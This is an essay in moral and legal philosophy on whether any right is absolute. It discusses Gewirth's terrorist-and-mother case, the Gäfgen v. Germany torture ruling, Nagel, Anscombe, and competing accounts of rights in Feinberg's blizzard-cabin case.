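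"Innocent" passes the third test because a person's innocence depends on what he has done or is doing, not on what will happen if others spare him. The man in the cave is just as innocent when the water rises or more explorers gather behind him. A right restricted to innocent people therefore leaves open the question of whether a disaster could justify infringing it. "Wrongful" fails this test, at least in spirit, because killing the man would not be wrongful if a big enough disaster justified it. The word therefore includes the exception that Gewirth wanted to exclude.

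A right that passes all three tests is a suitable candidate for an absolute right, but it is absolute only if nothing could override it.

### Do people ignore rules that have exceptions?

People use the rule against murder to influence behaviour as well as to describe what is wrong, and the most accurate wording may not be the one that best prevents killing. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this possibility in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), an essay about when honest people may lie. He observes that people insist "don't kill" is absolute, then make allowances for soldiers and for anyone who stops a gunman in a school. In his view, they call the rule absolute, although it isn't, because a rule does little to make anyone hesitate unless it is labelled as having no exceptions.

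A reader of the essay objected that the commandment bans murder, and that the exceptions are part of what the word means. Believers still take the ban very seriously, the reader argued, so a rule can have exceptions without losing its force. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that this was the wrong kind of example, because "murder" already expresses condemnation and so a ban on it still sounds exceptionless. The defender suggested a better test would be a rule that openly lets people use their own judgment, such as telling doctors to do no harm unless harm seems like a good idea, which would reassure few patients.

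This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it changes the claim. The revised rule for doctors is a problem because it leaves the exception to the discretion of the person who wants to make it. The law about the thief in the night also has an exception, but the householder cannot create it by persuading himself that the killing is a good idea. So a rule may keep its force despite having exceptions, provided they are narrow and easy to check rather than vague or easy to abuse.

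Both sides offered only examples, and the ban on murder is a poor test of either theory. Most people would not kill their neighbours whatever the rule's wording, because they have no wish to, and the prospect of a long prison sentence gives the others a reason not to.

### One treaty with both kinds of rule

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the member states of the Council of Europe, contains rules of both kinds. Article 2 protects the right to life but does not forbid deaths from force that was absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. It also allows executions, although later protocols abolish the death penalty in the states that have ratified them. Article 15, which lets governments suspend some obligations during a war or public emergency, adds an exception for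 deaths caused by lawful acts of war.

Article 3 is a single sentence that bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, and it lists no exceptions. Article 15 bars governments from suspending it, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

One explanation for the difference is that good cases for an exception come up more often with killing than with torture. Police officers regularly face people who will kill someone within seconds unless somebody stops them, and bystanders can usually see the danger. A ban on killing with no exception for these cases would leave victims defenceless. Defenders of torture have to imagine a prisoner who knows something vital and will reveal it in time only under torture.

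Even so, article 2 does not let a government kill whenever killing would do more good than harm. None of its exceptions would permit doctors to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. A society can therefore write exceptions into its rule on killing and still exclude the one that many defenders of absolute rules fear most.

### *Gäfgen v. Germany*

In 2002 the police in Frankfurt faced a case close to the imaginary ones. On 27 September a law student named Magnus Gäfgen lured an 11-year-old boy, the son of a banking family, into his flat and suffocated him. He hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive away and demanded one million euros from the parents. Police watched him collect the ransom early on 30 September and arrested him that afternoon. He told them other kidnappers were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

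The next morning the deputy chief of police, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and to have it inflicted if the threat didn't work. His department heads had repeatedly opposed the idea and suggested bringing Gäfgen face to face with the boy's family instead. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way by helicopter to cause him intolerable pain. After about ten minutes, Gäfgen revealed where the body was. Daschner wrote in a note for the file that day that he had acted only to save the boy's life.

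A German court convicted Gäfgen of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment. It excluded everything he had told investigators before the trial, but he confessed again in court. The two officers also stood trial, and the court rejected their defence of necessity, holding that the protection of human dignity allows no exceptions and no balancing of interests. It convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. But it gave them very light sentences because it accepted that they had wanted only to save the child and were exhausted and under great pressure. It fined the officer €3,600 (60 daily payments of €60) and Daschner €10,800 (90 daily payments of €120), but suspended both fines, so neither man would have to pay unless he offended again.

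Gäfgen took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2010 its Grand Chamber held, by eleven votes to six, that Germany had violated article 3. The majority found that the threat was not cruel enough to be torture but classed it as inhuman treatment, which article 3 also bans. They accepted that the officers had been trying to save a child, but this made no difference, because the ban applies whatever the person mistreated has done and even when somebody's life is at risk. They described the officers' fines as "almost token" and too small to deter others. By the same margin, the court held that Gäfgen had nevertheless had a fair trial.

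The six judges who dissented on article 3 in the Grand Chamber thought that Germany had already done enough to put the breach right, so their votes do not mean that they found the threat acceptable. The German government admitted that the police had breached article 3. It argued that Gäfgen could no longer claim to be a victim, because the German courts had acknowledged the breach and punished the officers. An earlier panel of the court had accepted this argument by six votes to one.

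People can accept an exceptionless rule and still sympathise with those who break it. The German court refused to say that the officers were justified, but it took their motives into account when it sentenced them. The Grand Chamber worried that this kind of leniency can weaken the rule. If officers know that they will receive a suspended fine for threatening a suspect with torture, some may decide to make the threat anyway.

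### Where an absolute ban ends

The legal scholar Natasa Mavronicola has written the fullest defence of reading article 3 as absolute, in a book with the subtitle *Absolute Rights and Absolute Wrongs* (2021). In an interview with Heri (2022), she separates the question of whether anything can ever displace a right from the question of where its limits lie. Nothing can displace an absolute right. People often confuse the two questions. Someone who says that a slap is not torture is describing the limits of the ban, not trying to displace it by claiming that torture is acceptable in an emergency.

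Mavronicola uses this distinction to explain why the ban on torture did not conflict with the rights of the kidnapped boy. As far as the police knew, he was alive and suffering, and his own right under article 3 gave the state duties to protect him, including duties to investigate properly and send out search parties. But a duty to protect people never requires the state to use every possible means, or it would have to put a camera in every home. In her view, it does not include a duty to torture or ill-treat a suspect. The police could therefore respect Gäfgen's right without failing in any duty to the boy.

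Someone who thinks the boy's life mattered more than Gäfgen's suffering may find this too convenient. Mavronicola has shown that the law can be consistent, since courts do not have to recognise a duty to save people by torturing others, but she has not shown that the limit is morally right. If the boy had been alive and the threat had saved him, a critic could accept her legal reasoning and still believe the police had been right to threaten Gäfgen.

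The harder problem for her is that the limits of article 3 depend on circumstances. The article applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. In *Gäfgen*, the European Court of Human Rights listed factors that judges may consider, including how long the treatment lasted, how it affected the victim, and the victim's age and health. The list also includes the treatment's purpose, the motive behind it and whether it took place in an atmosphere of high tension. If a good enough motive could bring an interrogation below the minimum, judges could allow exceptions to the article while saying it had none.

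Mavronicola responds by restricting what judges may consider when they set the limits. She adapts Gewirth's three tests to the law, proposing that a court's account of an absolute right must be able to guide behaviour, must rely only on reasons connected with the wrong that the right forbids, and must not covertly displace the right. Judges could therefore consider the victim's age, because the same treatment may be far more cruel to a child than to an adult. They could not consider how many lives an interrogation might save, since that has no bearing on how cruelly the police are treating the suspect. The principle is sensible, but motives will be difficult to classify. An interrogator's wish to humiliate a prisoner is part of what makes the treatment degrading, and it would be odd for judges to consider bad motives and ignore good ones.

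Her main critic, Steven Greer, rejects the view that the ban is absolute. In *Is the Prohibition against Torture, Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Really "Absolute"* (2015), he argues that absoluteness is neither stated in the relevant treaties nor a necessary feature of them. He says that lawyers have attributed it to the ban and that other interpretations are possible. Mavronicola (2017) defended the usual view in a reply. Greer (2018) responded that she and another critic, Neil Graffin, had ignored most of his arguments and that he had already dealt with the rest.

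Greer is right that article 3 doesn't contain the word "absolute". But it contains no exceptions, although other articles of the treaty do, and article 15 rules out suspending it. The court's interpretation is at least a natural one. Even if the ban is absolute only because judges and lawyers have chosen to treat it that way, as Greer argues, they may have had good reasons.

### Exceptionless laws without absolute rights

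Suppose that no moral right is absolute, and that torturing one person would be justified if it were the only way to save enough others. It still wouldn't follow that the law should allow torture in those cases. A legislature can't write a law that allows torture only when it is justified, because officials will apply the law whenever they believe that a case is justified.

Suppose that in 100 cases the police are convinced that torturing a suspect will save a hostage, but they are right in only one. In the others, the hostage is already dead, the suspect knows nothing, or he sends them to the wrong place. If the law permits torture when it is necessary to save a life, the police will torture all 100 suspects, because they believe it is necessary every time. They will save one hostage and torture 99 people for nothing. That hostage would die under a law without exceptions, but such a law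 may still be better. If the police were right in 50 of the 100 cases, the argument for an exception would be much stronger.

Nobody knows the real figure, and *Gäfgen* is only one case, but it shows how such mistakes happen. Daschner had the right man and believed that the boy might be alive, but the boy had been dead for days. The case also shows that an exception for emergencies would need preparation. Daschner's plan required an officer trained to cause pain without leaving marks and a doctor to supervise, and a police doctor had agreed to take part. A state that wanted to be ready to torture people in rare emergencies would have to train and employ torturers, who might then find reasons to use their skills more often.

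*A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* defends this kind of reasoning in general terms. A utilitarian who judges each act by its consequences seems bound to say that torture is sometimes obligatory. Indirect utilitarians apply the test of good consequences to rules, institutions or habits of mind instead, and let these guide people's actions. The article argues that a sophisticated version of indirect utilitarianism can support the Convention's right not to be tortured, and suggests that similar reasoning would support the absolute ban on slavery and almost absolute rights, such as the right to life.

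The usual objection, which the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart made famous, is that this is rule worship. If the purpose of a rule is to prevent suffering, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would prevent more suffering. A person who followed it anyway would care more about the rule than about the people it was supposed to protect.

This objection doesn't work against a legislature, which has to choose between laws and can't decide every case in advance. If the law without exceptions leads to less suffering overall, the legislature is choosing it for the sake of the people it protects. The objection is more serious for a police officer with a suspect in front of her. One answer is that her confidence is weak evidence, because the officers in the other 99 cases were just as confident. Even if her aim is to prevent suffering, she has good reason to follow the rule unless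 she can point to something that makes her case different.

But suppose the officer really is in the one case where torture would save the hostage, and has excellent evidence that she is. If no right is absolute and nothing else makes torture wrong here, a defender of the exceptionless law should admit that breaking it would be morally justified. He can still argue that the state should prosecute her, because acquitting her would encourage officers who mistakenly believe they are in such a case. Many people will find it unfair to punish someone who acted rightly. A lenient sentence may reduce the unfairness, though it would also weaken deterrence. This position doesn't require anyone to believe that obeying the law is always right, so it isn't rule worship, but it also can't show that torture is an absolute wrong.

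A society could likewise have good reason to forbid all murder, meaning every intentional killing of an innocent person, even if a few such killings would be justified, because people who are tempted to kill are bad judges of when killing is justified. Legislators could give this real reason in public and say that they don't trust anyone, including themselves, to pick out the exceptions. They wouldn't have to pretend that morality has no exceptions, as people do in Yudkowsky's account. Someone who denies that any moral right is absolute can therefore support a law against murder that has no exceptions, and even a matching absolute legal right. She needs a different argument if she also believes that murder in this sense is morally wrong in every possible case.

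## Has any right been shown to be absolute?

The argument against absolute wrongs starts from the premise that no right is absolute. So far, only individual cases, such as the man stuck in the cave, have supported that premise. Gewirth thought it was false. He set out the general argument he saw behind such cases, then tried to show that at least one right holds even under the worst threat he could think of. If he succeeded, the woman who believes that murder is always wrong and that every right has limits is mistaken about rights.

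### The argument from disaster

For any right, a critic can imagine circumstances in which respecting it would lead to a disaster. Gewirth put the critic's reasoning in three steps. Let R mean that people fulfil a certain right, let D mean that a disaster occurs, and let O mean "it ought to be the case that":

1. If R, then D.
2. O(not D).
3. Therefore, O(not R).

If respecting someone's right to life would cause a great disaster, for example, and that disaster ought not to occur, then people ought not to respect the right in that case, and so the right is not absolute.

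Gewirth replied that anyone can build the opposite argument by choosing a right whose infringement would be unspeakably evil. His example was a mother's right not to be tortured to death by her own son. Let E stand for the evil:

1. If not R, then E.
2. O(not E).
3. Therefore, O(R).

The word "then" works differently in the two arguments. In the disaster argument it links a cause to its effect, since respecting the right leads to a separate event, such as an explosion. In Gewirth's argument the evil, torturing the mother to death, is itself the infringement of her right and not a further effect of it, just as lying to you is the infringement of your right not to be lied to. Gewirth could therefore describe the mother's right as he did without breaking his own rule that the description of a right must not mention the disasters that might follow from respecting it.

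Whether either argument begs the question depends on how we read its second premise, "The disaster ought not to occur." If it means only that there is a strong reason to prevent the disaster, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be an even stronger reason to respect the right. If it means that people must prevent the disaster whatever they have to do, the conclusion follows, but nobody who believes in absolute rights has any reason to accept the premise. Gewirth also noticed that a critic who thinks people must always prevent certain disasters is himself an absolutist.

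His own argument has the same weakness. If "the evil ought not to occur" means that nothing could justify the evil, the premise already assumes that the mother's right is absolute. If it means anything less, the right might still be overridden.

The two arguments also conflict when a son can save a city only by torturing his mother to death. If both second premises are true without qualification, he both ought and ought not to respect her right. We can't determine from the arguments alone which premise to qualify, so Gewirth described such a case in detail and argued that the mother's right prevails.

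### Abrams and his mother

Suppose a secret group of political extremists has obtained nuclear weapons. To prove it, they kidnap a leading scientist, show him the weapons and release him to confirm this publicly. They then announce that they will destroy a large, distant city unless one of its residents, a politically active young lawyer named Abrams, tortures his mother to death in public, in a way and at a time and place they choose. They have already murdered several prominent people in the city, so the threat is credible. They want to show their power and expose their opponents' moral pretensions.

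Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse. His basic moral principle, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires everyone to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being, because people need both to act at all. He thought this ruled out using anyone merely as a means to the well-being of others, and that torturing one's mother to death would be such an extreme violation that "wrong" is too weak a word. A heroic rescue is better than merely right because it goes beyond duty, and Gewirth believed that at the other extreme are acts so base that a decent person won't even consider them.

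Gewirth even objected to the suggestion that Abrams might only pretend to torture his mother and then hide her. The terrorists could easily see through the trick, but his main complaint was that even raising such questions seems to leave open the possibility of taking part. This is too strict, because a man who fakes a killing is trying to keep his mother alive.

The thousands of people in the city are as innocent as the mother, and they may object that Abrams is letting them die to avoid doing wrong himself. Gewirth's answer was partly practical. People who make threats like this may not keep their word, and if Abrams gives in they will probably demand something else. He would be committing a certain evil to prevent one that is only threatened. Gewirth also quoted the English philosopher Philippa Foot, who observed that if Abrams had a duty to comply, anyone could make us do wrong by threatening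 to do something worse.

He admitted that this depends on what the person making the threat demands. If someone will kill hostages unless you break a trivial promise, you should obviously break it. Abrams's case is harder because lives are at stake whether or not he complies.

Gewirth recommended what he called concrete absolutism. An abstract absolutist sees only two options, torturing the mother or letting the city be destroyed, and cares only about keeping Abrams free of guilt. A concrete absolutist also rules out the torture, but looks for other ways to save the city, such as offering to publicise the terrorists' grievances while the police search for the weapons. This would be good advice in a real emergency, but an absolute right has to hold in every possible case, including one where the talks fail, the police find nothing and the terrorists always keep their word. According to Pomona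 College's notes on the case, a concrete absolutist would still tell Abrams to refuse. Gewirth therefore needed an argument that works even when refusing is certain to destroy the city.

### Three defences that Gewirth rejected

Absolutists often reply that Abrams would not be responsible for the deaths in the city. Gewirth agreed, but he thought the usual reasons were inadequate.

One of these reasons is that if Abrams refuses, he doesn't intend the residents' deaths, either as an end or as a means. He only foresees them, as a pilot who bombs an ammunition depot may foresee the deaths of a family next door. Gewirth answered that people can be responsible for side effects. A factory owner who releases poisonous chemicals wants only to make and sell goods, but if he has good reason to believe the chemicals will kill people, he is to blame when they do.

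Defenders of the doctrine of double effect, the standard form of this distinction, could reply that the doctrine has never excused all side effects. Nagel (1972) explains in *War and Massacre* that it permits unintended deaths in war only if they are not out of proportion to the objective. But this doesn't help Abrams much, because he would have to ask whether sparing his mother was worth thousands of lives, and an absolutist wants to avoid that comparison.

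Another defence relies on the difference between killing and letting die. Abrams would kill his mother if he complied, but would only let the residents die if he refused, and our duty not to kill people is stricter than our duty to save them. Gewirth replied that the right to life also gives us a duty to save people when we can do so without a comparable sacrifice. Anyone who could rescue a drowning man by throwing him a rope, and doesn't, has done something seriously wrong.

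Here Gewirth gave up a good defence too quickly. Throwing a rope harms nobody, whereas Abrams can save the city only by torturing someone to death. We can accept a duty to rescue people and still deny that it ever requires, or even permits, an act like that. Mavronicola took this view of the police who threatened Gäfgen.

The last defence that Gewirth rejected was that respect for persons takes priority over avoiding bad consequences. He found the distinction unclear, because Abrams might be failing to respect the residents by letting them die when he could have saved them. The defence also doesn't account for some kinds of disrespect being more serious than others. Stealing from someone fails to respect him, but it may be the only way to save another innocent person's life, as when the neighbours broke open the locked box to get the drug.

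### The principle of the intervening action

Gewirth's own defence relies on his principle of the intervening action. Under this principle, you are not morally responsible for harm that your action or inaction leads another person to cause, provided that person knew the relevant circumstances and either intended the harm or caused it recklessly. Their action is the more direct cause, and unlike yours it is sufficient for the harm as it actually happens. After Abrams refuses, the terrorists must still decide to destroy the city, so under the principle they alone are responsible for the deaths.

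Gewirth used the principle to answer a further objection. If Abrams is justified in refusing, and the residents die as a result, their deaths may seem justified too. Their rights to life would then not be absolute, although they are just as innocent as his mother. Gewirth replied that this inference is a fallacy, because the justification for Abrams's refusal doesn't extend to what the terrorists do next. The terrorists violate the residents' rights without justification, so those rights can be as absolute as the mother's.

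Gewirth illustrated the principle with Martin Luther King Jr. Critics repeatedly told King he was to blame for the disorder, riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. By Gewirth's principle, the opponents who turned to violence were responsible. Gewirth added that King could have said the American republic was not worth saving if saving it required sacrificing the civil rights of black Americans.

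Most people will agree with Gewirth about King, but perhaps for a different reason. King was defending people's basic rights by means he was entitled to use. Suppose he had instead led marches to demand a longer parade route, knowing that each would provoke a massacre. His opponents would still have been the murderers, but we would also blame him for marching. Whether he should have marched seems to depend partly on the importance of his cause, which the principle leaves out.

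### Testing the principle

Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism Notes for March 6*, raises the same difficulty by making the terrorists' demand trivial. Suppose they will destroy the city unless Abrams sings a song on television. If he refuses because he dislikes his voice, the terrorists' action still intervenes, so the principle clears him of responsibility for the deaths, even though he clearly ought to sing.

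Gewirth would have agreed, since he thought you should break a trivial promise to save hostages. He could say that the principle covers only responsibility for deaths, and that Abrams may still have a duty to prevent deaths that other people would be responsible for. This is a sensible reply, but if Abrams can have a duty to save the city from the terrorists, showing that they would be responsible for its destruction doesn't show that he may let it happen. Gewirth would need a separate reason to think the mother's right outweighs that duty.

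Green also considers what happens if Abrams gives in. The terrorists' threat then leads to his mother's death through his own action, which he takes knowing the circumstances and intending to kill her. Under a strict application of the principle, the terrorists bear no responsibility for her death and Abrams bears all of it. Pomona College's notes on a later class discussion call this strange, since the terrorists forced the choice on him. The natural correction is that several people can share responsibility despite an intervening action. But then Abrams might share responsibility for what happens to the city if he refuses.

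The most important test for absolute rights is a case without the terrorists. The principle applies only when another person brings about the harm. As the same notes point out, it doesn't apply when somebody must choose between violating one person's rights and letting hundreds die of a disease. Suppose an epidemic is about to kill everyone in Abrams's city, and doctors can make a cure only from a hormone that his mother would produce while he tortured her to death. The story is absurd, but an absolute right has to hold even in absurd circumstances. Abrams can't appeal to the principle here, because no terrorists intervene. He could still say that he doesn't intend the deaths, that he only lets people die, or that he must respect his mother, but Gewirth had already rejected each of these as a sufficient defence.

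Even when people cause the harm, their last action may come before the agent's refusal. Suppose the terrorists start an automatic countdown that will stop only if Abrams tortures his mother to death on camera, and they die in a car crash before he refuses. Nobody acts between his refusal and the explosion, so on Gewirth's wording the principle no longer protects him. It is hard to believe that a car crash could change what Abrams may do to his mother.

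Gewirth had another argument available, since he held that nobody may protect one right by violating another that is at least as important. On this view, the residents have no right to have Abrams torture his mother for their sake, whether the danger comes from terrorists or from a virus. This gives the result Gewirth wanted in every version of the case. But the argument holds only if the number of people whose rights are at stake makes no difference, which anyone who would torture one person to save a city denies.

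The philosopher Jerrold Levinson criticized Gewirth's article in 1982, and Gewirth held to his view in his reply, *There Are Absolute Rights* (1982). Mavronicola (2012), in *What is an ‘absolute right’?*, cites their exchange as an example of the debate about whether any moral right is absolute, but she separates that debate from her own question of what it means for a right to be absolute in law. The European Court of Human Rights can make the ban on torture legally absolute by applying it without exceptions, but its judgments can't show that Abrams would be wrong to torture his mother.

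### Refusing to consider it

Gewirth's belief that a decent person won't even think of torturing his mother resembles a 1958 remark by the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She wrote that she does not want to argue with someone who really thinks, in advance, that having an innocent person judicially executed might be worth considering, because "he shows a corrupt mind". Nelson (2022), in *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints*, quotes this as a typical statement of absolutism.

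*Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?* explains Anscombe's distinction between acts that are unjust in the circumstances and acts that are unjust in themselves. Using someone's machine without permission is normally unjust, but it may not be if you need to blow the machine up to divert a flood. Having a court execute an innocent person is unjust in any circumstances. Anscombe also applied her absolutism to politics. She opposed Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and published a pamphlet explaining why.

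Anscombe's attitude has good sense in it. A judge who would condemn an innocent man for a good enough reason could be persuaded to do it by anyone who can make a bad reason sound good, so we may want judges who would never consider it. But this argument, like the case for exceptionless laws against torture, is about which habits of mind are safest. It doesn't show that no reason could ever be good enough. A philosopher can also ask whether an act might be justified without being tempted to do it.

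In *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain the refusal. He thought utilitarians are mainly concerned with what will happen, and absolutists with what they are doing to people. He tentatively suggested that we should be able to justify our treatment of a person to that person. A rescuer can tell a passenger on a sinking ship that she has to leave him behind to save the others, but a torturer can't justify himself to a prisoner by telling her that he is pulling out her fingernails because he needs the names of her confederates.

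Nagel saw that a utilitarian would be willing to say this to the prisoner, but he thought the utilitarian would really be offering a justification to the world at large and expecting the victim, as a reasonable person, to appreciate it. Many people will feel the difference between justifying an act to the victim and justifying it to the world, but it is not a proof. Abrams could tell his mother that thousands of people will die unless he tortures her, and she might even agree with him.

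Nagel also denied that absolutists self-indulgently put their own purity above other people's lives. Murder can stain a person's character only if there is already something wrong with murder, so the wish to stay pure can't be the basic reason against it. And if killing someone were justified, the killer would not sacrifice his integrity by doing it. This answers the charge that Abrams cares only about keeping his own hands clean, although the residents can still say that he has made the wrong choice.

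### When every option is wrong

Gewirth thought that Abrams could refuse and remain innocent, because the guilt would fall on the terrorists. Nagel was less confident, and believed that when the harm from obeying an absolute prohibition is overwhelming and extremely certain, it may become impossible to keep obeying it. But he did not conclude that breaking it would then be justified, and wrote that "It does not become all right."

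Nagel called a situation in which a person can't avoid doing wrong a moral blind alley. People can get into one through their own fault, for instance by becoming engaged to two people at once and so having to break at least one promise. Nagel suggested that the world, or another person's actions, might put someone who has done nothing wrong in the same position. This idea conflicts only with the principle that if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it, and is not contradictory in itself. A person in a blind alley ought to avoid both of two wrongs and can't.

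On this view, both the disaster argument and its mirror image might apply to Abrams. He would then be obliged both to save the city and to spare his mother, so either choice would be wrong. Pomona College's *Nagel’s absolutism Notes for March 8* contrast this with Gewirth's position and say there is something right in the idea that moral rules may not rank all our options.

Nagel's view has the odd consequence that a right could be absolute even though respecting it is sometimes wrong. If Abrams is in a blind alley, torturing his mother would not be justified, so her right could still be absolute by Gewirth's definition, but respecting it would also be wrong. This is a serious drawback, since most people who believe in absolute rights want them to determine what Abrams should do.

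### Doing one wrong to prevent twelve

The terrorists in Gewirth's story threaten a different kind of wrong from the one they demand. Nelson discusses a case from the British philosopher Nicholas Denyer in which the two wrongs are of the same kind. Someone threatens to dismember a dozen babies unless you dismember one. An absolutist has to say that you must refuse, even though twelve people's rights will then be violated instead of one person's. Philosophers call this kind of rule an agent-relative constraint. It forbids you to do a certain kind of act even when doing it once would reduce how often other people do it.

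Critics find this odd because, if dismembering babies is so terrible, it seems that we should want it to happen as rarely as possible. Nelson points out that this objection begs the question if it simply assumes that we must always minimise what is bad. A better version of the objection is that constraints complicate moral theory. Someone who values only pleasure needs just one way of responding to value, which is to produce as much pleasure as possible. An absolutist who values human life needs a second way, because he has to say that the proper response is sometimes to honour life by not killing, even when killing would leave more people alive.

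Denyer tried to show that utilitarians accept a constraint of the same kind. He imagined twelve neighbours who will potter in their gardens at the weekend, each producing 10 units of happiness when they could have produced 11. By utilitarian standards, all twelve will have failed to do their best. If Denyer kidnapped, bound and gagged them, they could do nothing better than keep breathing, so each would be doing his best. The only failure would then be Denyer's own. But a utilitarian would tell him to leave them alone. Denyer argued that the utilitarian must therefore think it wrong to commit one failure in order to prevent twelve.

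Nelson, who is sympathetic to absolutism, shows why this doesn't work. A utilitarian wants to produce as much happiness as possible and doesn't separately aim to increase the number of people who do their best. The neighbours produce 120 units of happiness if Denyer leaves them free and far less if he ties them up, so the utilitarian tells him to leave them free. The absolutist, however, forbids dismembering the one baby even if that would lead to the best result.

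Absolutists therefore can't defend their view by claiming that everyone shares its awkward feature. Nelson suggests they could instead say that morality is complicated and a theory should be only as simple as the facts allow. That is a fair answer to the charge of complexity, and it leaves the absolutist's belief about the babies consistent, but it gives someone who would kill one to save twelve no reason to change her mind.

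### Can several rights be absolute at once?

Absolute rights to receive things can conflict, as when a man sells one watch to two people. Rights that only require others to refrain from something avoid this problem, since anyone can respect them all at once, however many people hold them.

This works only if the rights concern what you do to people and not everything that results. Nagel observed that there could not coherently be an absolute ban on bringing about the death of an innocent person, because sometimes an innocent person will die whatever one does. But a doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two dying patients does not kill the other, so she can still obey a ban on killing. Nagel likewise said that an absolutist must never commit murder but need not do whatever it takes to prevent it. If she had to do both, she might have to commit one murder to stop several others.

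A person who has already set something dangerous in motion may be unable to avoid killing. The driver of a runaway trolley, for example, will kill either one person or five. Gewirth worded his most general absolute right to avoid a conflict in this case. He held that every innocent person has a right not to be the intended victim of a homicidal project. By "project" he meant a deliberate design, which a driver whose brakes have suddenly failed does not have.

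He causes more trouble for his argument by including a duty to save people in the right to life, because that right then requires more than restraint. When terrorists threaten the city, he can say that they are the ones who violate the residents' rights. But in an epidemic, he would have to say that torturing the mother is too great a harm for the duty to rescue to apply. That is plausible, but he would again have to explain why the harm is too great however many lives the torture would save.

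### What Gewirth's argument leaves unproved

Gewirth showed that imagining a disaster is not enough to refute an absolute right. The critic also has to show that preventing the disaster matters more than respecting the right, and critics who use the disaster argument simply assume this. He also showed that the mother and the residents can all have absolute rights without contradiction when the danger comes from other people. He was right that refusing to do something terrible does not justify what others do in response.

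Gewirth did not show that nothing could ever justify Abrams in torturing his mother. The principle of the intervening action doesn't cover natural disasters, and even in the terrorist case it shows at most who is to blame for the deaths. His further claim, that nobody may protect a right by violating an equally important one, would complete the argument, but he needed to defend it against people who think the number of lives at stake matters.

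The same gap affects his general right. Gewirth began with a mother and son only to sharpen the issue, and he thought that most of his arguments applied equally to friends and strangers. Suppose the explorers in the cave have an hour before the water reaches them and use it to plan how to kill the man who is blocking the way out. He is innocent and they are killing him by design, so Gewirth's general right seems to forbid it. But the danger comes from the water, and no other person's action intervenes between their refusal to kill him and their deaths. Someone who thinks the explorers may kill him can therefore accept everything Gewirth says about the terrorists' guilt and still deny that this right is absolute.

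## What happens to a right when it gives way

Gewirth looked for a right that would hold even if respecting it meant the destruction of a city. Most rights give way to much less, which seems to show that they are not absolute. But some philosophers believe that rights never give way, and that whenever one seems to, people have misunderstood what the right covers.

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, described a case that philosophers often use to test these views. An unexpected blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. He will die if he stays outside, but he finds a cabin its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window and shelters inside for three days, eating her food and burning her furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that he may do this, but they disagree about whether he infringes the owner's rights.

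### Four claims that can't all be true

Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, turned the story into a puzzle with four claims:

1. The owner alone has a right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty to stay out unless she lets them in.
3. So nobody else may use the cabin unless she lets them in.
4. The hiker may use the cabin, although she hasn't let him in.

Each claim looks true, but claim 4 contradicts claim 3. One could give up claim 4 and say that the hiker must freeze on the doorstep, but Shafer-Landau would do this only as a last resort. If the hiker may go in, either claim 1 is false or one of the steps from claim 1 to claim 3 fails.

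### Three accounts of the break-in

On the pro tanto account, the owner's right gives everyone a strong reason to stay out of her cabin, but during the blizzard the hiker's life outweighs that reason. Claims 1 and 2 are true only of a pro tanto right and a pro tanto duty. Claim 3 doesn't follow from them, because people may act against a pro tanto duty when they have a stronger reason to do so.

Feinberg traced one version of this account to the American philosopher William Frankena and explained it by distinguishing a claim from a right. He used "claim" here for something weaker than a claim-right. Two people can each have a good claim to something only one of them can have. At most one has a right to it, but the other's claim is still real, and anyone who sets it aside has to show what outweighed it. In the same way, the cabin's owner would always have a claim to keep strangers out, but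 during the blizzard that claim would not amount to a right.

Feinberg and Thomson preferred the infringement account. On their view, the owner has a full right throughout the storm, and the hiker has a full duty to her to stay out. He justifiably infringes her right, just as the neighbours justifiably infringe your right to the drug in the locked box.

Shafer-Landau complained that defenders of this account had never said where the reasoning from claim 1 to claim 3 goes wrong. He thought that if the hiker has a duty to stay out, it follows from the meaning of "duty" that he may not go in. Kiesewetter (2023) replies in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number* that claim 2 is true in the sense that the hiker has a directed duty to stay out. But a directed duty is not the same as what someone must do all things considered, so it doesn't follow that he must stay out.

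Shafer-Landau defends specificationism. He thinks the owner's right was always that others stay out except in certain emergencies, such as the blizzard, so she never had a right to keep out people who would otherwise die. On this view, Claim 1 is too broad. Everyone has a duty to respect the narrower right, and nobody may ever breach it, but the hiker hasn't breached it. Shafer-Landau would treat every other apparent infringement the same way, and he concludes that if there are any moral rights, all of them are absolute.

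| | Pro tanto account | Infringement account | Specificationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's right during the blizzard | A weighty consideration that the hiker's need outweighs | A full right that the hiker justifiably infringes | A narrower right that doesn't apply to the hiker |
| The mistake in the four claims | Claim 3 doesn't follow from a pro tanto duty | Claim 3 doesn't follow from a directed duty | Claim 1 is too broad |
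| Is her right absolute? | No | No | Yes |

A person can use different accounts for different cases. Feinberg thought that killing an attacker in self-defence probably doesn't infringe the attacker's right to life, because that right may not extend so far. But he thought that someone who blows up an aggressor's tank to save his own life infringes the right of the child strapped to the front of it, even if he is justified, and would have a strong obligation to make amends to her parents.

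### Can anyone state all the exceptions?

If the owner's right has exceptions built into it, we can ask what they are. According to Feinberg, a complete statement of the right to life would have to define killing, specify what the right permits in war, self-defence and capital punishment, set priorities for cases where not everyone can survive, and specify how much people must do to rescue one another. The statement would be at least as long as a book, and nobody has written it. Feinberg also thought that people who agree that there is a right to life would split into "a hundred quarreling sects" over the details. A specificationist can call the right absolute only by admitting that we don't know exactly what it is a right to.

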